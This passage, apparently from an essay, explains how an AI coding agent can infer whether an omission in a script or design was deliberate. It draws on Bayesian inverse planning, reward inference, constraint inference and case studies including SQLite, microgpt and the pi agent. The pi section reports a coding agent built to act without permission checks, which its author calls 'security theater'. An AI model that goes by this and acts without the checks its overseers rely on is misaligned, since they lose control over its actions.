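A second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, with the same toy and 64 preschoolers in four equal groups, bears on this difference. Children whom the experimenter taught directly went on to find an average of 0.50 other functions. The average was 0.75 for children who watched from about two metres away as she taught another child, and 1.31 for those who watched her teach their own parent. In the fourth group, she talked to herself, said "I like to make my toy squeak" and pulled the tube twice, and the children found an average of 1.00.

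Children seem able to learn from a lesson meant for someone else, as long as that person knows roughly what the children know. The children may simply have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, though Bonawitz and colleagues note that they learned about the squeaker equally well. When the experimenter was only amusing herself, the children had no reason to think she had shown them everything.

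A script written for personal use resembles this last case. It shows that the author wanted to copy some files, but it wasn't meant to tell a reader which features a backup should have. A setup guide for new staff is closer to a lesson. If it lists every step of the backup and never mentions retrying, a reader can fairly infer that they needn't retry by hand. A note from one technician to another falls between these two cases. The writer may not mention that the network disk disconnects at night because both technicians know it, and an agent that doesn't could wrongly conclude from the note that the disk is reliable.

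Gricean reasoning usually suits stories and sketches better than scripts. Hemingway wrote for readers and expected his omissions to affect them, and the overrunning lines in a designer's sketch are a signal to clients. Scripts also contain some messages to people, though, such as comments, log entries and descriptions of past changes.

The missing retries can still be evidence of the author's goals when the author had no reader in mind. Someone who wants retries has a practical reason to write them, since they make the backup work better. In the middle equation, the author now chooses code for how well it does the job instead of how well it informs a reader. The inference may even become stronger, because an author who had considered retries, wanted them and could add them without effort would be unlikely to leave them out as often as one time in three, the rate assumed in the worked example.

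Grice's maxims apply directly to the user's request because, unlike the script, it is addressed to the agent. A user who had thought of retries and wanted them would probably have asked for them along with the fix for spaces. Their absence from the request is a good reason for the agent not to add them, but it is weak evidence about why the script's author left them out, especially if the user has never read the script.

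People also leave things out of requests because they take them for granted. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz, in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, found that children from about five consider what a learner already knows when they judge how much a teacher should explain. A user may likewise see no need to say that the script should still stop when a copy fails, so the agent shouldn't treat the omission as permission to change that behavior.

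## How can a designer's goals be worked out from the finished thing?

The backup script's author made choices that are evidence of their goals, even though they probably weren't trying to tell a reader anything. Cognitive scientists use the term inverse planning for working back from what somebody did or made to what they wanted. As Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner explain in *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, people know from planning their own actions what a sensible person would do with a given goal and constraints. They can then work backwards by asking which goal would have made the result likely.

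### Bayes' rule and the missing retries

Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into a calculation:

```text
P(goal | artifact) ∝ P(artifact | goal) · P(goal)
```

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal seemed before anyone looked at the artifact. The likelihood, P(artifact | goal), is how probable it was that someone with that goal would make this artifact. Multiplying the two for each goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1 as before, gives the posterior, which is how probable each goal seems afterwards.

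If an omission can only be deliberate or accidental, the agent can weigh each clue by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the clue turns up when the omission is deliberate than when it is accidental. A clue with a ratio of 1 is equally common in both cases, so it doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

Suppose 10,000 backup scripts have no retries, and the omission was deliberate in 3,000 of them. All figures in this example are illustrative. An agent that knows nothing else about a script should assign a probability of 0.30 that the omission was deliberate. It then sees that the rest of the script is careful work. If 60% of the deliberate cases and 30% of the accidental ones show such care, the ratio is 2. The agent also finds a past commit, or saved change, that removed a retry loop. The removal could still be an accident, since people lose code when they rewrite things.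 If such a commit appears in 20% of the deliberate cases and 1% of the accidental ones, the ratio is 20.

| What the agent knows | Deliberate scripts that fit | Accidental scripts that fit | Probability of "deliberate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries are missing | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0.30 |
| The rest of the script is also careful work | 1,800 | 2,100 | 0.46 |
| A past commit also removed retries | 360 | 21 | 0.94 |

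The commit does most of the work. Without the evidence of careful work, it would have raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.90.

The last row assumes that the clues are independent given the explanation, so among the accidental scripts, careful ones are as likely as the rest to have lost a retry loop. But accidental removals might happen mostly when a tidy-minded programmer rewrites a whole script. If all 70 accidental removals among the 7,000 scripts were in careful scripts, instead of 21, the posterior would fall to 360 / 430, or 0.84. If slapdash programmers cause the accidents instead, careful work makes the commit even stronger evidence than the table suggests.

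Dependence between clues causes larger errors when an agent combines many weak ones. Comments, sensible names, consistent indentation, a log and a check that the disk is attached might each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplied together, they raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.93. But if all five come from one habit of neatness, they should count as a single clue, and the probability is again 0.46.

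### Adding up the possible pasts

The calculation is only as accurate as its likelihoods, so an agent needs some way to estimate them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked on this problem for household robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They noticed that by the time a robot arrives, the people living in the house have already shaped it to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, somebody has probably been walking around it.

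The robot hasn't seen any of this walking, so it has to consider every history that could have led to the room it sees:

```text
P(state | goals) = Σ P(past | goals), over every past that ends in that state
```

Suppose Alice can cross a room by four equally short routes, two of which would break a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she has an even chance of leaving it intact on one crossing. If she cares a lot, it will almost certainly survive. One crossing that leaves the vase intact therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of her caring, and ten such crossings give a ratio of about 1,000.

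Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, represents goals as numerical weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases. It starts with a guess at the weights and calculates how probable each past is, given those weights and the present state. It then calculates how the weights would have to change to make each past more likely. It averages these changes, with more probable pasts counting for more, adjusts the weights and repeats. Finally, it adds the inferred weights to those representing the robot's instructions.

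In one test, robots in a small simulated room were instructed to go to a purple door, with no mention of the vase. A robot that followed only the instructions walked through the vase. The algorithm gave broken vases a negative weight, so its robot went around. The algorithm also gave carpets a small positive weight, but only because Alice's likely routes crossed them.

A robot that avoided all unnecessary changes would also have saved the vase, but another test shows that avoiding changes isn't always enough. A toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery, and again the instructions mentioned only the door. One of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and its robot delivered the other battery. The two methods that penalised changes failed this test because they treated using the battery as a side effect to avoid.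 An editing agent with a rule to preserve everything would have the same weakness, since some artifacts need a change to keep doing what their authors wanted.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. Her trips couldn't have broken it, so its survival was not evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. The script's author may be in Alice's position. If the office used to back up to a disk inside the machine, where copies hardly ever failed, the author had no reason to add retries or to decide against them. The missing retry loop is then very weak evidence of what they would want on a network drive.

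The algorithm also needs the length of time Alice has been acting. If that figure is too high, the algorithm still infers accurately what she wants to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants things done. For example, someone who has picked two apples in a hundred steps doesn't seem to care much for apples. An agent could make the same mistake with a script from 2015 by treating eleven years without retries as a firm preference, when someone may have written the script in an afternoon and nobody may have opened it since.

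These tests took place in tiny worlds, and Shah and colleagues supplied the rules of each world and the features that might matter. Nobody has a comparable list of every way an office script could have come about. The algorithm also assumes that good conditions result from people's efforts, but sometimes they don't. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did nothing to arrange.

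### What else the author could have chosen

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, place this method in a more general framework. They treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which may be implicit. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running, so the robot can infer that they preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. To use the framework, a robot needs to know the options and what each would lead to. It then assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better ones:

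```text
P(choice | goals) = exp(β · value of the choice) / Σ exp(β · value of each option)
```

The values depend on the person's goals, and β plays the same role as α in the Rational Speech Act model. The two models are equivalent when applied to instructions in words. The state of a room counts as a choice from all the states it could have been in.

In the backup script, the options might be a plain loop and a loop with retries. Suppose β is 1, an author who wants visible errors assigns a value of 2 to the plain loop and 0 to the retry loop, and an author who wants retries assigns the reverse. The first author writes the plain loop 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time, so a plain loop gives a likelihood ratio of about 7 in favor of the first author. If neither author had heard of retry loops, both would write the plain loop and the ratio would be 1. Jeon and colleagues warn that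 implicit options are risky because the robot can't see the list of options and may get it wrong.

Their formula for combining several kinds of evidence multiplies the likelihoods together, and so makes the same assumption of independence as the table above.

### What people infer from objects

People seem to take the available options into account without being taught to. Hurwitz and colleagues asked 108 American adults to judge whether one person had copied another's tool. Each tool had a coloured handle and a rod, and its builder had used it to press a button inside a puzzle box. The builders chose from either two or ten handles and either two or ten rods. One box had a round hole that accepted every rod, while the other had a star-shaped hole that accepted only one.

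When two builders with the round-holed box made identical tools, 33% of participants suspected copying if the builders had two handles and two rods to choose from, and 83% did if they had ten of each. This fits the odds of two random choices matching, which are one in four for the smaller set and one in a hundred for the larger. When the rods matched, participants suspected copying in 52.8% of cases with the round hole but only 21.5% with the star-shaped hole, where both builders had needed the same rod. A match is weaker evidence of copying when there is another good reason for it, which psychologists call explaining away. The hole made no difference to judgements about matching handles, which worked equally well in both boxes.

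A model based on inverse planning predicted these judgements better than models that ignored the number of parts or the shape of the hole. People gave the rods more weight than the model did, perhaps because the rods were the functional parts. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* reports a similar pattern in children aged seven to nine, who were less likely to infer copying from identical designs when the design was efficient.

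An agent can explain away an omission in the same way. If the script's author worked on a system without a retry tool, that is enough to explain the plain loop. But if the author used a retry function in the line above, leaving it out of the loop looks much more like a choice.

People can also infer what someone was doing from accidental traces. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, propose that observers mentally reconstruct the events that left the evidence, then infer the person's state of mind from those events. Their proposal is similar to Shah and colleagues' sum over possible pasts, but it is a theory of human thought.

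In *From chopped to cooked*, Yang, Wong and colleagues asked one group of people whether each of 18 simple video-game kitchens was designed for making tomato salad or onion salad. Another group estimated how long each salad would take to make in each kitchen. The difference between the two estimates predicted the first group's judgements, with a correlation of 0.97. People evidently assumed that a kitchen was designed for whatever it made easier.

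When the question was whether a kitchen was designed for one cook or two, the correlation with estimated times fell to 0.59. It rose to 0.97 when Yang and colleagues also counted the cutting boards. Participants apparently combined the simulation with a shortcut, taking two boards as a sign of two cooks.

By this logic, the agent should ask what the bare loop makes easier. It makes a failing disk easier to notice and a complete backup harder to get on an unreliable network, which suggests its author cared about noticing faults. But Yang and colleagues told their participants that every kitchen was designed for one of the two purposes. The agent doesn't know whether anyone designed how the loop behaves when something fails, and a layout can make something easier by chance.

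### Rules inferred from what somebody avoided

A missing feature is a kind of avoidance, and robotics researchers have a method for inferring rules from what people avoid. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model what someone would do if free to pursue a known goal, compare this with what the person did, and look for the rule that best explains the difference. The best rule forbids as much of the expected behaviour as possible without forbidding anything the person did.

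In their model, adding a rule makes the observed behaviour more likely by this factor:

```text
1 / (1 − q)ᴺ
```

Here *q* is the probability that a person without the rule would have broken it on one occasion, and *N* is the number of occasions on which the rule wasn't broken. Suppose half of all authors with no rule against retries would include them in a network backup. One script without retries then doubles the odds that its author has such a rule, and five separate scripts multiply the odds by 32. If only one author in a hundred would add a Portuguese translation, five scripts without one multiply the odds of a rule against translations by 1.05.

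A script lacks infinitely many things, but an absence is informative only if the thing was likely to be there. In one simulation, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because travellers to the bottom-right corner would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban.

The method can also find rules that don't exist. If it can combine rules freely, the best-scoring answer forbids everything the person didn't do. For a script, that would mean the author objected to every missing feature. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one rule at a time and stopping when the next improves the fit too little. They first learned from other walks how people crossed an empty floor, then tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. It correctly found the obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three permitted places as forbidden.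 In simulations, false rules became more common with fewer demonstrations, and an editing agent often has only one script to learn from.

The original method requires every demonstration to obey the rule, and its mathematics is exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, such as copying files to an unreliable disk, where a person's tolerance for risk also matters.

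A more basic difficulty for the backup script is that, in this research, a constraint can be something forbidden or something impossible. A car that never exceeds 100 km/h may have a law-abiding driver or a weak engine. Likewise, five scripts without retries are good evidence that something kept the author from including them, but the author may have disliked retries or not known how to write them. The method can't distinguish a deliberate omission from an ignorant one unless the agent has other evidence of what the author was able to do.

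### Stated goals and the situations behind them

Sometimes an author or user does state a goal, in a request, a comment or a description of the project. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that even a stated goal should count only as evidence of what the person wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the person had in mind.

In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, and tests it on land with only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava. Her formula gives no sensible score for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

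Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to choose a formula that produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. On land without lava, a formula that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Her choice between them is therefore no evidence of which she would prefer, and the robot should remain uncertain about lava. They combined this inference with cautious planning, in which the robot judges each step by its lowest score under any plausible goal. In simulations with simple labels for each terrain, the robot reliably avoided the lava. It did less well with a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes misclassified it as the target.

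A request to make the script handle file names with spaces has a similar gap. The user was probably picturing an ordinary night when every copy works. Quoting the two names and replacing the loop with `find` would then both give the result the user wants, at least if the records are all in one folder. The two fixes differ only when a copy fails, and the request provides no evidence about that case.

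Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that cautious planning has a drawback. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

### When the agent has the wrong author in mind

All these methods rely on a model of how people turn goals into actions, and a wrong model can lead to confident but wrong conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. An observer who assumes this person chooses sensibly, apart from random errors, will conclude that they want to smoke.

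False beliefs cause similar errors. In another of their examples, someone walks past a closed noodle shop. They may not want noodles, or they may have set out for the shop without knowing it was closed. Similarly, the script's author could have wanted retries but wrongly believed that the network drive's software already provided them. The code would look the same if the author had rejected retries.

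Evans and colleagues handle this by inferring a person's beliefs and biases together with their preferences. In a simulated case, someone ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Their model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, because the doughnut shops were tempting places to stop on the way. However, this flexibility allows more explanations to fit the same behaviour, and the agent may be unable to choose between them.

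Another way to misjudge an author is to assume they were trying to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call people literal if they simply pursue their own goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions that will show a robot what the goal is. In their example, a robot watches someone walk on a pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed.

A robot that starts with even odds on whether grass is forbidden sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, so a robot that expects a literal person raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two in three. A pedagogic person who knew that grass was allowed would walk on it to show this, so a robot that expects teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking to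 work.

Suppose someone writing a plain copying loop would have been equally happy with or without retries, and wrote the shorter version. An agent that assumes the script was written to teach it something will wrongly conclude that the author was warning it against retries.

Milli and Dragan proved that these mistakes aren't equally bad. In any task where the human and the robot share the same payoff, the possible pairings have this order, from best to worst, though neighbours may tie:

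1. A pedagogic human with a robot that expects teaching.
2. A pedagogic human with a robot that expects literal behaviour.
3. A literal human with a robot that expects literal behaviour.
4. A literal human with a robot that expects teaching.

Each robot responds in the best possible way to the kind of human it expects, so the first pairing ranks above the second and the third above the fourth. The second ranks above the third because a pedagogic human adapts their behaviour to help a literal-minded robot. A robot that wrongly expects the human to be teaching therefore never does better than one that fails to notice when the human is.

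Milli and Dragan also tested the idea on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch and that the learner's score would add to their own pay. As the proof predicts, assuming that people who played for themselves were teaching led to worse inferences about which colours were dangerous than reading the teachers literally. More surprisingly, the literal reading did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could have been due to chance. One reason is that people taught inconsistently, and only 70% of those with a learner fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the robot that expected teaching became less accurate, but not by enough to explain the whole result.

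Giving the robot a more realistic model of people didn't help, and Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse. In their example, the more accurate model describes exactly how often people with each goal take each action, but the robot starts with the wrong odds on the goals. The less accurate model infers goals better because its error happens to offset those wrong odds. An agent could have an excellent model of how programmers write backup scripts and still misread this one if its starting figure of 0.30 is far off.

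For a script written with no reader in mind, the literal assumption is both safer and more plausible.

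## Which clues separate a deliberate omission from neglect?

An agent that can't ask the backup script's author whether retries were left out on purpose has to look for evidence of a decision. The table ranks nine common clues by likelihood ratio, strongest first. The order is a judgement, and a good example of a low-ranked clue can outweigh a poor example of a high-ranked one.

| Clue | Example for the backup script | How it can mislead |
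|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated non-goal | A comment: "no retries, a bad disk should stop this" | The comment may be out of date or copied from another script |
| 2. Decision record | A dated note comparing retries with stopping | A later decision may have replaced it |
| 3. Rejected proposal | A colleague offered a retry loop and the author declined | The author may have disliked the code, not the idea |
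| 4. Removal in the history | A past change that deleted a retry loop | A rewrite may have lost the loop by accident |
| 5. Test of the bare behaviour | A test that fails if the script tries a file twice | The test may record whatever the script happened to do |
| 6. Consistency | None of the office's scripts retry | They may all come from one template |
| 7. Care elsewhere | Tidy logging and a check that the disk is attached | Careful people also overlook things |
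| 8. Conventions of the genre | Short personal scripts rarely retry | The office may now depend on a script that began as a personal one |
| 9. The author's skill | An experienced programmer wrote it | Experts write hasty scripts too |

The first five clues are specifically about retries. Someone who wrote a comment about retries, turned down a patch that added them or deleted a retry loop had usually thought about them first. The last four clues would look much the same whichever feature was missing. Tidy logging, for example, is equally good evidence that the author rejected retries or email alerts, so it can't show which of the script's missing features anyone considered.

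A decision record often contains more than a comment because it lists the alternatives and the reasons for the choice, which an agent can check against current conditions. It ranks slightly lower because teams tend to file such records and forget them, while anyone who changes the loop will probably see a comment beside it. Tests are less likely than comments to go out of date unnoticed, because a test fails when it no longer matches the code. However, programmers often write tests for old code simply to record what it does, faults included, before they change it, so a test may not show that the behavior was intended.

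Consistency is most useful as a clue when the pattern of omissions fits a reason. If none of the office's scripts retry, the author may still not know how to make them. But if the scripts that fetch web pages retry and the ones that write to disks don't, the author evidently knows how and seems to want disk errors to show.

### SQLite's gaps

SQLite is a small database engine that programmers build into other software. Its developers publish how it differs from other databases and admit which differences were mistakes, so an outsider can check guesses about its missing features against their explanations.

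For example, SQLite's functions for changing letters to upper or lower case deliberately ignore accented letters and other alphabets, though from the code alone this could look like an English speaker's oversight. SQLite's developers had two reasons. The rules for changing case in Unicode, the standard covering the world's writing systems, were still in flux when they designed the engine, and a change to those rules could have corrupted existing databases. The tables needed for full support are also larger than the whole SQLite library. The rules have since settled, but the size of the tables is still a reason for the omission. An agent that found only the first reason would wrongly conclude that none remained.

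The same reader would mistake a different gap, this one an oversight, for a deliberate choice. A primary key is the column, or set of columns, that identifies each row of a table, and SQLite sometimes lets it be empty. SQLite's developers describe this as a bug that came from "an historical oversight". It looks deliberate because the rest of SQLite is just as permissive. SQLite will store a word in a column meant for whole numbers, or 2,000 characters in a column declared for 50, and its developers call this flexibility a feature. Their care also makes an oversight seem unlikely. The programmer Simon Willison quotes SQLite's creator, D. Richard Hipp, as saying in 2019 that the team spent probably half its time writing tests.

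By the time the developers noticed the bug, so many databases depended on it that they decided to keep it. As with the early stop in the backup script, people had come to rely on an accident, and an agent might learn that only from the documentation.

Even a published list of omissions needs careful reading. SQLite's list of unsupported features includes the commands that grant and revoke users' permissions, which its developers say "would be meaningless" because a SQLite database is an ordinary file and the operating system controls access to it. They give no reason for leaving out several ways of altering a table. In an older version of the list, they explained that features near the top were likely to be added soon. The first was the right join, a way of combining tables that SQLite now supports. Simon Willison (2021) pointed out in *"SQL Features That SQLite Does Not Implement" needs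 updating* that the list still included a command for deleting columns after SQLite had added it.

Some gaps are deliberate but temporary. In 2024, Hipp explained why SQLite doesn't accept queries that begin with the table's name instead of SELECT. He thought the feature was useful, but he expected the SQL standard to adopt some version of it and wanted SQLite's version to match. He planned to wait until the standard or PostgreSQL, a larger database, added it. An agent that added the feature today would give Hipp something he wants, but would cause him trouble because its syntax might not match the eventual standard.

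SQLite also shows why a rejected proposal can be weak evidence. Its source code is in the public domain, and accepting an outsider's code takes so much legal paperwork that the developers don't normally consider it worth the effort for small changes. They may turn down a patch and then write the same feature themselves. In May 2026 they added a file of instructions for coding agents that rules out agent-written code. On such a project, a rejected proposal is evidence about the feature only if someone gave a reason related to it.

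Removals need similar care. In 2024, Hipp explained that he had deleted a value from SQLite's internal instructions because nothing was using it. Willison's software, which read that value through an undocumented route, broke. The removal was deliberate, but Hipp considered the value unnecessary, not harmful. An agent asked to restore something removed for that reason mainly needs to show that somebody uses it and that the drawbacks of restoring it are acceptable.

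Many open-source projects put a copyright notice at the top of every file, so an agent tidying SQLite's code might see the lack of one as an oversight. According to SQLite's instructions for agents, *AGENTS.md*, "no copyright or license header should ever be added" because the code is in the public domain. This explicit non-goal is about as strong as a clue can be, because it names the missing thing, gives the reason and is written for the reader most likely to add it.

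### What pi leaves out

In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Zechner (2025) explains why some features are missing from pi, a program he wrote that lets a language model work on code from the command line. Pi gives the model four tools, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running commands. It has no to-do list or planning mode, can't run commands in the background, and never asks for permission before acting.

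From the code alone, pi would probably look like an early version that didn't yet have its rivals' features, and its lack of permission checks would look like a security hole. But Zechner had used one of those rivals, Claude Code, for months and had a reason for each omission. He finds that to-do lists confuse models more often than they help. He left out background commands because they need tracking and cleaning up, which an existing terminal program called tmux already handles. He considers permission checks mostly "security theater" once an agent can read private data, run code and reach the network. Security specialists could well dispute that, and an agent might reasonably warn a user about the missing checks, but Zechner left them out deliberately.

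Other gaps in pi are unfinished work. Pi can't yet show a command's output while the command is running, which Zechner calls a simple fix. It also lacks compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits. He would like to add both. Code quality wouldn't distinguish these gaps from the deliberate ones, since the same skilled author left all of them in a program with extensive tests.

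Zechner's general philosophy doesn't separate deliberate omissions from neglect either. His rule is "if I don't need it, it won't be built", and he says he hasn't personally missed compaction. An agent that knew the rule would expect him to reject compaction, but he wants it. A stated preference for minimalism is therefore much weaker evidence than a statement about the particular feature. Zechner makes such a statement about to-do lists, planning mode and MCP (a standard for connecting models to outside tools), writing that pi "does not and will not" support them.

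Those refusals apply only to Zechner's own version of the project, and he urges people with different needs to make theirs. According to *Pi Mono*, a page of notes on the project, version 1.0, released in 2026, keeps the small core and lets users adapt it with extensions. If a user asks an agent to add to-do lists to their own copy, Zechner's dislike of them is a reason to build the feature as an extension, but hardly a reason to refuse.

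### Karpathy's 200 lines

Karpathy's *microgpt* presents a 200-line Python program that trains a small language model and generates text with it. The program uses no outside libraries, so it handles numbers one at a time and runs far more slowly than it could. If the program had no comments, a reader might think the programmer didn't know about NumPy, the usual Python library for fast arithmetic.

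Karpathy writes in the opening comment that the file is the complete algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency", which rules out neglect. An agent that added NumPy would make the program faster but defeat its purpose, which is to show every step in plain Python.

The program's history also supports reading its omissions as deliberate. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), a blog post, describes how one part of the program was simplified. To learn, the program has to work out how a small change in each number would affect its error. In early revisions, every addition and multiplication carried its own small function for this. In the final version, each operation stores a few numbers, and a single loop uses them to do the calculation. One deletion may be an accident, but a series of revisions that keep making a program smaller strongly suggests that someone wanted it small.

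The comment about efficiency doesn't account for everything, though. Compared with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, microgpt leaves out the bias terms, the constants added at each layer, and uses a simpler method of keeping numbers within a manageable range. The blog post notes that the later models LLaMA and Mistral use the same simpler method, so Karpathy may also have been following current practice. A reader who took GPT-2 as the standard would miss this and attribute both changes to teaching, so an agent that relies on a genre's conventions needs to know how old they are.

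Karpathy put his main reason at the top of the file, where an agent will almost certainly read it. SQLite's developers put most of theirs on a website, and Zechner put his in a blog post. An agent that reads only the files it has to edit could miss both, so it should search a project's documentation before deciding that its author was careless.

### Rough drawings and plain prose

Drawings seldom come with a change history, so an agent has to rely more on the weaker clues. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD* (computer-aided design), Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) studied how architects use roughness. They sent a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 replied. Each respondent saw the same building as a precise line drawing, a shaded image and a pencil-like sketch.

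Among the respondents who used CAD, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, 33% the line drawing and 22% the shaded image. Only 8% would choose the sketch for a final presentation. Those who preferred it for early drafts generally said that it showed the design was preliminary and kept attention away from undecided details. The stage of the project is therefore a strong clue. If architects do what they said, they show sketches more than six times as often at a first presentation as at a final one, so a rough drawing in a folder of early proposals is probably meant to be rough. However, these percentages come from only about 36 people and are based on what they said they would do.

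Roughness also affected how people said they would make changes to a drawing. While 69% would draw directly on the sketch, only 33% would draw on the shaded image. An agent that cleaned up the sketch might therefore discourage the corrections that the sketch's author wanted. Leaving it rough has a drawback, though, since the architects found the precise line drawing clearer and easier to understand.

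All three images came from the same finished computer model, and software added the pencil strokes to the sketch. Someone who saw only the sketch might wrongly conclude that nobody had worked out the exact dimensions. A design's rough appearance can be good evidence of how its author wants people to respond without reliably indicating how much work went into it.

Plain prose can mislead in the same way. Pi gives its language model a short list of plainly worded standing instructions, such as "Be concise in your responses". Together with the descriptions of the four tools, they come to fewer than 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). An editor who compared them with the much longer instructions in rival products might take them for a first draft and expand them. Zechner kept them short because he thinks the best models have already learned in training what a coding agent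 is and don't need 10,000 tokens of explanation.

The text's general advice includes an oddly specific rule against using commands to display a summary of what the model has just done. A hurried author would be unlikely to include that. The rule suggests that the author had watched the model work and added words where they were needed, which makes the brevity elsewhere look more deliberate.

### What designers say about their own intent

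Designers' accounts suggest that many reasons for design decisions are never recorded where an agent could find them. For *Towards Decoding Design Intent*, Luz, Grandi and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners in 2022, including an architect, a scriptwriter and a video game artist, each of whom explained how one of their projects came about. Participants described losing the reasons for their decisions between stages, especially when they handed work to somebody else. The game artist found it hard to convey everything about a character to the animators. A manufacturing designer said of the intent behind a part, "I don't think it was documented", and added that people just had to know what the designer wanted.

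The same manufacturing designer had put holes in a 3D-printed brake pedal and explained that they let loose powder flow out after printing. Anyone looking at the finished pedal would probably guess that the holes were there to save weight. An agent that made this guess and was asked to strengthen the pedal might reasonably check the added weight, fill some of the holes, and leave powder trapped inside. It would have been right that the holes were deliberate but wrong about their purpose.

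A magazine designer gave an example of the opposite mistake, which is to take a lack of time for a deliberate choice. The designer had wanted part of a photograph to stand out from the page, but neither they nor the retouchers had time. A reader who saw a restrained layout by a skilled professional could easily think the restraint was intended. Skill and care show that an author was able to do more, but not that they had time.

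These interviews probably make design look more deliberate than it is. Participants chose which projects to show, and the scriptwriter admitted they wouldn't have discussed one that embarrassed them. Memory is also unreliable. One 3D artist described failing to recreate effects from their own old work. An agent that asks the author why something is missing may get a reason invented afterwards, so a note written at the time is usually better evidence. The author's answer today is still the better guide to whether to add it.

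Luz and colleagues see a related problem for generative AI, which they say learns from finished works with captions. A caption may describe a brake pedal with holes, but it rarely explains the powder. Software is a better source because its history can preserve rejected versions along with the final one, as microgpt's does, though it often records few reasons.

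## Do language models notice omissions and grasp what they mean?

An editing agent should notice that the backup script's loop tries each copy only once, infer why, and act on that inference. It can succeed at one step and fail at the next. For example, a model might explain fail-fast design correctly when asked, then add a retry loop by default. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and more often with poems, medical notes and short conversations than with scripts.

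### Noticing deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub pull requests. The score, F1, penalises both missed lines and false reports:

```text
F1 = 2 × lines correctly listed / (lines deleted + lines listed)
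```

If ten lines are missing and a model lists twelve, eight of them correctly, its F1 is 16/22, or 73%. These are some of the results for the 14 models tested, in per cent:

| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 |
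| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models did worse at finding deletions when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a model copying out a long missing passage can just continue.

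Fu and colleagues suggest that language models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input. Attention works by matching against keys, which are sets of numbers computed from each piece of text, so a deleted line leaves nothing to match. To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and its score on code rose from 35.7% to 64.9%.

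This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The marker also shows how many gaps there are and where, which would help any reader, whether or not it uses attention. Some evidence suggests that attention can register an absence. The 2025 paper *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* describes internal features that a particular word switches off. In one case, the word "twitter" draws attention away from another word and suppresses the feature, so when the feature is active, it partly encodes that "twitter" is missing. Attention may therefore register the absence of something specific better than an unspecified gap.

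The scores are out of date, as the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still has Gemini 2.5 Flash at the top and lists no current frontier model. Coding agents can also easily avoid the problem by running `diff`, which compares two versions of a file and prints every deleted line. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could solve their tasks.

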